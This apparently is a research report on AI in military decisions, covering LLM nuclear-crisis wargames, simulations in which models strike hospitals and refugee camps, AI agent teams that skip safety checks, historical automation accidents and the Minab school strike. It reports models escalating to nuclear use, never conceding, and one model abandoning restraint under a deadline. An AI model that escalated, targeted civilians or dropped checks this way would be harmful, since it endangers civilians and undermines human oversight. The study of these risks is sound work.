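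On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. Surrender was −95, returning to the starting position was 0, and full nuclear war was 1,000. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850.

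| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages fit 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 percent is one case and 14 percent is two. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

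Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its level of force after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. In more than 600 moves, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves.

### Restraint that ended at a deadline

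GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. The median of its highest moves was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game and won three quarters of those with a deadline.

In one game about a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted a large conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had announced the same level of attack that it chose, so it was not bluffing on that turn, though Payne interprets the episode as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint. Gemini predicted wrongly because it relied on the earlier pattern.

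This resembles the problem Simpson and colleagues describe, in which a long record without incident makes people more confident just before it stops being a reliable guide. An army that tested a model only in exercises without a time limit might conclude that it was cautious, then receive very different advice when a commander had to decide under a deadline.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rewarded harmless answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override it. He cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training. The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Running the same scenario both ways would isolate the deadline's effect.

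### How much did the game cause the escalation?

The instructions gave the models reasons to be aggressive. One scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line when it decided to press its advantage. One leader was described as unpredictable, which Gemini treated as a role to play. A model that follows such instructions may be showing obedience or acting ability more than a general preference for war.

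The scoring probably mattered too. Players won by gaining territory, and every game had a winner, including those that reached full nuclear war. A real leader who starts such a war may lose the country's cities whatever happens to the disputed territory. The accident rule could also make a move more extreme but never milder.

However, the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing ground. Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns in the same scenario. The game's design can explain why escalation was common, but not why the models differed.

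People might escalate in such a game too, since nobody dies in it. Drinkall cites Emery, who suggested in 2021 that abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral consequences from the players. Payne had no human players, so the results cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne points out that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also an imperfect comparison, because few crises have been severe enough to test people's restraint.

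Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with national security experts by giving both the same crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The Army students who softened Donovan's proposal showed the same gap between models and people on a small scale. Both cases involve older models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the models armed forces are now adopting.

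Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate risk is their advice. If a model never generates a concession, a commander who asks it for five options may get five ways to use force. A headquarters could require every list to include at least one way to de-escalate, and have an officer write one if the model's version is too weak to be a real choice.

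### Choosing civilian targets

Drinkall adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues to measure how often models attack targets protected by the laws of war, which escalation scores do not show. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries in a 14-turn air war and chose three actions per country each turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

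The 30 possible actions included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a power station. Striking a purely civilian target breaks the principle of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on its military value and the likely harm to civilians.

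| | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 17% | about 33% | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation that had any | 5.4 | about 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

A simulation contained up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1.4 percent of them. But the strikes were clustered, and simulations with any civilian strikes had about five on average, whichever model was playing. The models seem to differ mainly in how often they strike civilian targets at all, and less in what they do after the first strike, which an average error rate would not show.

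Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike, using the average of three historical cases. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The average estimate for civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a model can look acceptable on a single question and become more dangerous as a conflict goes on. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

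These figures are more useful for comparing models than for making predictions about war. Half the available actions were military strikes, which, as Drinkall acknowledges, may have encouraged aggression. Few headquarters would give their software a menu that included bombing a refugee camp, but planning software that writes freely could propose such a strike without a menu. Drinkall also had no human baseline. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to choose any civilian strike, and it chose significantly more of them than Gemini-2.5 did. The differences between Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4o on civilian strikes were not statistically clear.

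Such differences still matter to an army choosing a supplier, because two models that write equally viable plans could differ fourfold in how often they propose an unlawful attack. A test that measured only speed and fuel would not reveal this.

### When several agents share the work

In these simulations, one model made all of a country's decisions. Newer command systems divide work among several programs, as the Air Force's did in May 2026. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. They traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

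Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

The tasks were civilian, in software and consulting, and involved no enemy trying to mislead the agents, but the same problem could arise in a headquarters. One agent might choose an infrared weapon and leave the cloud check to the agent planning the route, while that agent treats the weapon's suitability as already settled. A human staff would normally assign the check to a particular officer, and a headquarters could likewise assign it to a particular agent. A trial would need to show that the agent still does the check when the weather report is late or false.

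## Case reports from air defence, nuclear warning and recent wars

Nobody in a trial expects to die if the software is wrong, but people have died in real accidents. The best inquiries into those accidents establish almost minute by minute what a computer reported and what its users did next. The older cases involve no modern AI, but the people in them had to decide whether to use force based on what a screen showed, as commanders using AI now do.

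### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects on radar and classifies them. Depending on its mode, it either needs a person's approval to launch an interceptor or launches one automatically.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path resembled that of such a missile. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was about to hit them, and they fired, killing both airmen.

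The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, named several causes. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact their battalion only through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. They had trained on generic threats and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

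The human in the loop had almost nothing to check the software against. A more sceptical crew would have had the same missing reply and weak radio link, and would have had to risk their own lives on a hunch.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his book Army of None that the screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crew should prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so by his account it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot.

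The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. The batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight certain successes and one probable. In the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook only one sortie in 4,100 for a missile would have produced ten false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Iraq's attacks were light and many friendly aircraft were flying, so the board wanted operators to have more control. The 2003 record suggests adding the ratio of friends to enemies as a third test, alongside Simpson and colleagues' tests of harm and urgency. This ratio can change from one war to the next even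 when the missile and the time available stay the same.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, put much of the blame on uncritical trust in automation. He traced that trust to Army leaders, who had treated automation as a reason to train crews less, even though supervising a machine that is usually right takes more expertise than operating it by hand.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

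The Vincennes's Aegis combat system, then the Navy's most advanced, recorded what its sensors detected. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare this data with what the crew had said and remembered. The tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian code. But in the control room, someone reported a military code, others identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain heard that it was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. The military code probably came from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the code reader set to the airport's distance instead of moving it to follow the airliner.

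Fogarty attributed the mistakes to stress and what he called "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew expected a fighter to attack, they interpreted later readings to fit that expectation. Salimi and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models.

This case is strong evidence against assuming that people are the safe part of a system. A simple program that compared each altitude with the previous one would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. If software had controlled the missiles and fired only at descending targets, the passengers might have lived.

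The Aegis system still contributed to the confusion. Its large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read changing numbers off a small display and work out the trend while the ship turned and its guns fired. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens. Analysts later found in the records that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

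The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship sent repeated radio warnings and heard no reply. A recent attack also gave him reason not to wait. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had faulted the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship. The captain of the Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, later wrote that he had already judged the airliner to be no threat. He was watching the same aircraft on similar equipment, but his ship was not in the gun battle.

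### Two false nuclear alarms

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

Officers at Strategic Air Command called NORAD, the American and Canadian headquarters that ran the warning system. Staff there checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. Screens at different headquarters also showed different numbers of incoming missiles, which would make little sense in a real attack. The officers concluded that the alarm was false and stood the bombers down.

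The fault was in a communications computer. It constantly sent test messages to show that the lines were working, in the format of an attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip, worth less than a dollar, turned some of the zeros into twos. Engineers kept the same equipment running to find the fault, and it produced another false alarm three days later. NORAD then changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning.

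The officers had a lot of practice at doubting such warnings. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, reported 147 false alarms in 18 months, about two a week, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack had begun. Operators who see false alarms that often learn to check them, whereas a Patriot crew in its first days of war had seen hardly any. Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore a real one, and it is impossible to tell from any record whether these officers would have recognised an attack in time.

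On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. Just after midnight the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Within minutes Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket flames.

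Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, though this was weak evidence at first because missiles would not yet have come over the horizon.

Petrov's main argument relied on an idea from outside the system about what the enemy would want to do. Hunter and Bowen think machines lack this kind of abductive reasoning, although a current language model could easily produce the same argument if asked. Petrov also said afterwards that he had been far from certain. The story rests largely on his interviews and on Soviet officers' recollections, which became public in the 1990s. There is no published inquiry comparable to Fogarty's.

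Neither Petrov nor the officers in Nebraska could have launched a nuclear missile. Several people stood between the faulty machine and a war, so no single doubter saved the world in either case. The bomber crews could also start their engines while they waited, which prepared them for an attack and could be undone in a minute. A Patriot crew with a missile apparently about to hit them had no such intermediate step.

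### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, on software called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and therefore possible targets for air strikes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man. They also said that before the military adopted the list, a check of a sample had found errors in about 10 percent of cases.

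The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

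Both sides agree that software combined intelligence about individuals and that a person had to approve each strike. They disagree about how much that person checked. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would probably settle this, but the military has not published any, and no independent inquiry has examined them.

If the officers are right, the approval was a very poor test, because checking that a target is male can catch an error only when the software has picked a woman. It would not catch the error if the software picked a man because he shared a militant's name or now had a phone that a militant used to own. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would not belong there, though the military did not attack everyone on the list.

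Urgency also does not easily explain the 20 seconds. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could have spent five minutes on each of the 37,000 names in a little over two weeks. Officers must sometimes confirm a target's location quickly, because he may leave a house within the hour, but they could have examined whether he was a militant long before anyone found the house.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces as using AI to help choose targets, select the type of force and assess how many civilians an attack might harm. Lavender, as the officers described it, was used only to help choose whom to target. Commanders still decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and even a perfectly accurate list would not have changed that decision.

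### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published in September. It comes from Bloomberg reporters who spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

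The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances had separated the site from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

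In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other possible targets. It was then among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, which included assessing how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

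The officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know where this expectation came from. If staff did expect such warnings, they took the absence of one as evidence that the data were sound. That would be an error of omission, which Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test could not detect.

Central Command's specialists in civilian harm did not review the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such teams map civilian buildings, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these units across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The review was customary but not compulsory, and the officials were unsure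 whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. But the munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones, quoted in Stewart and Ali's Reuters report *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, thought the strikes on the school and the compound next to it were simultaneous or nearly so. The difference matters because a gap of 40 minutes might have let someone watching stop the second missile.

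Reported death tolls also differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the general prosecutor in Minab, who in April gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Fox News reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180, and Asia Times cites a New York Times figure of at least 175. The American government has not confirmed any of these figures.

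### What the investigations have found

By early March, American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth announced a formal command investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command.

The officials who described that investigation to Bloomberg blamed accumulated small failures: outdated intelligence, compressed planning, too much reliance on AI, and the loss of staff who worked on civilian harm. They said the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that advisers to Hegseth told some staff in October that it would not be published until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation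 was continuing. The House and Senate both drafted provisions to force the report's release, but it seems not to have been released by early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission said the building was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence.

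The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account mentions only an old classification, not a commander. Both accounts could be true, but they would require different precautions. Checking the database against recent images would correct an old classification, whereas a report about a commander needs confirmation that he is there now.

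### What part did Maven play?

Nothing published so far establishes that Maven picked out the school. Bloomberg reported that people entered the site into the system with its mistaken label, and that it later emerged as a recommended target. The software may have ranked the site highly, or staff may have chosen it from a list that the software had only organised. In a March letter quoted by Asia Times, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked. The same month, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how American forces were using the system in Iran.

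Even US senators have had trouble finding out whether AI was involved in targeting in the US-Israel war on Iran. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, Iran's Mehr News Agency quotes Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Armed Services Committee, as saying that there was no reason to believe it had been, but that she needed to know this for a fact. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three other senior Democrats cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab, and asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News notes that the material the three senators released does not independently establish the failure.

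A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. If so, officers could be relying on a check that nobody has agreed to provide.

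Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both claims may have been true at Minab, since a person could have approved the target while still depending on a record that nobody had opened.

Armed forces also hit wrong targets because of outdated data long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had intended to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still had the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and made calls about it, but the attack went ahead. The case closely resembles that of the analyst's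 note of 2019. Together they suggest that the weak point is getting a correction from the person who notices a mistake to the people who plan strikes, and that faster planning leaves less time to do so.

After Minab, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. They have already caught some anomalies. This is the kind of learning from shocks that Simpson and colleagues hope for, though it came only after terrible harm, and nobody has published how many bad targets the new functions miss. The functions also give staff much better reason to expect Maven to catch mistakes, so staff may be even less likely to question the next error it misses.

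Two other reported cases involve AI more directly. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, examined the American strikes of February 2024 in Iraq. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether the algorithms made a mistake, since an attack on a correctly identified target can also kill a bystander.

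The other case is in the three senators' letter. US Special Operations Command Pacific reportedly distributed intelligence containing false information that an AI may have invented, and an interdiction operation based on it had to be aborted. The senators hint at the possible consequences by mentioning action against a "nuclear-armed adversary". This case is closer than Minab to the campaign-level decisions that Simpson and colleagues had in mind. Someone evidently discovered the error in time, and knowing how they did so would be at least as useful as knowing how it arose.

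### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September, the day before the UN mission reported, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses' main warning was that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

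The cases support this, but the hearing added little evidence about any of them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody appeared for Central Command, which had prepared the Minab target, or for Palantir, which had built the software. Abraham's article on Lavender was submitted for the record, but its evidence still comes from anonymous officers.

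### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

| Case | Time for the decision | Other evidence available | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Very little | Battery crew |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | Correct data on the ship's own displays | Captain |
| American alarm, 1980 | Minutes | Satellites, radars and other headquarters | Duty officers, by cancelling the alert |
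| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Little at first, apart from the oddly small attack | Petrov, by reporting a false alarm |
| Gaza, 2023–24 | About 20 seconds, which Israel's military disputes | Intelligence files | Approving officers |
| Minab, 2026 | Days of planning, years to correct the record | Satellite images and an analyst's note | Analysts, lawyers and commanders |

The time available does not by itself explain which cases ended well. Petrov had only a little longer than Rogers, and the planners of the Minab strike had far longer than either. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces watched a white car for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians. The watchers used the extra hours to collect more of what they took to be signs that the driver was a terrorist. An Air Force inspector general blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading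 new evidence as support for what one already believes.

Evidence from a separate source seems to matter more. In 1980 officers could check the sensors directly, without the failed computer. At Minab the images and the analyst's note were just as independent, but they never reached the target list. A headquarters could fix this by having software compare every target with recent images and with notes in other databases, which current AI is well suited to do. The check would need to use data that did not come from the original target file, or it would only confirm the old label.

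The USS Vincennes is a difficult case because the crew had good evidence available. Someone there should have had the job of arguing that the aircraft was harmless. The captain of the USS Sides concluded that it was harmless partly because he was not under attack, so a commander might reasonably give this job to an officer or a program not involved in the fighting.

In nearly every case, somebody had formal authority to refuse. The exception is the F/A-18 case, where the crew had no decision left to make once the launchers were ready. It is less clear what consequences the others would have faced for refusing. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. An officer in Gaza or Tampa who held back one target in ten would have slowed a campaign whose leaders wanted speed.

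### How often did it go right?

Accident reports are a biased sample. Fogarty investigated because 290 people had died, and nobody convenes a board of inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false track. Cases in which a person wrongly overruled a machine are even harder to find, unless the result was a disaster. Petrov's decision was secret for years, and there may be similar decisions that nobody has described.

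The number of uses is usually missing as well. The Defense Science Board could compare two lost aircraft with 41,000 sorties and nine missiles. For Iran, Lacey gives a figure of more than 13,000 American strikes, but there is no public count of how many involved Maven's recommendations or how many hit the wrong target. Another suspected error, besides Minab, is a strike in the city of Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. The UN mission also blamed American forces for that strike, but Central Command has denied launching any strikes there that day.

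Without such counts, a rise in disasters could reflect either a higher error rate or more strikes. Suppose an older process produces 2,000 strikes with four serious errors, and a faster one produces 13,000 with 13. The error rate has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, but the number of serious errors has more than tripled. An officer comparing the two systems might prefer the faster one, while people living near the targets would have more reason to care about the total number of errors and whether the extra 11,000 strikes were necessary.

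Central Command could answer some of this from its own records, if Maven logs when users open, change and approve a target. The most useful figure would be the number of targets that officers rejected, with their reasons. Rejecting 300 of the first 1,000 would mean that officers screened out many targets but still missed a school, while rejecting only two would mean that they were hardly checking targets at all.

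## What doctrine and policy reserve for people

Official texts set out which decisions armed forces allow machines to make, but they are weaker evidence of what officers do. In the United States, there are signs of a gap between policy and practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these tools identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in use. The group that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

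Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguishes that memo from a formal instruction. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons have more force because they are in a directive.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

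A March report by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgement when assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A person therefore does not have to approve every shot. American officials left "appropriate" vague on purpose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates.

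The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. If an officer selects a particular formation of tanks and launches missiles at it, the missiles are semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, because an operator who specifies only a general type of target has not selected one. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends drones against a formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. If the drones then find and attack the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the commander's target or selecting their own.

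Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the forces use them. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within set limits of time and area, and stops or requests instructions if it can't. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the basic rule on human judgement. A provision collected by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, would require written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

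Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. To qualify, a weapon must protect, for example, a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, and an operator must be able to intervene. It may fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and the rules on testing and human judgement still apply. The exemption resembles A3IC2's rule, which also gives software more freedom where delay is most dangerous. But it also seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

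### Software that never fires a weapon

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it generally does not cover software that writes campaign plans or ranks targets for a headquarters. Suppose such software nominates 200 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each. Because a person selected every target, the missiles fired at them count as semi-autonomous at most. The officer must still take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but the directive sets no minimum for the time or evidence behind an approval. As armed forces move target selection from weapons into planning software, the directive covers less of it.

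CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring parts of Maven under senior review, but it could also create a long queue, because suppliers update such software far more often than they redesign a missile. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House subcommittee is interested in a wider group of systems, including AI that influences decisions about force through operational planning, target development or the choice of weapon.

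Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out the same gap in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately trigger such accidents to make allies close their bases to American forces. An enemy that fooled one drone into hitting a village beside an allied airfield might gain more than by destroying a squadron. Reviewers who count only how often the drone hits the wrong target would miss this risk.

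### The targeting doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how forces choose what to attack, without announcing the change. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes an expected move from today's systems, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

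The change from approving to monitoring matters most when staff are overloaded. Suppose software proposes 120 strikes an hour and an officer needs a minute to examine each one, which leaves 60 unexamined in either role. If the officer is in the loop and must approve every strike, those 60 never happen and the force loses opportunities. If the officer is on the loop, they go ahead without anyone having checked them.

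The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This statement can be true of current practice while the doctrine describes a later stage, but how much it covers depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

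On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals, so software cannot hold a place in it, but it does not specify how many decisions those individuals must make themselves. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, and a human on the loop would meet that requirement.

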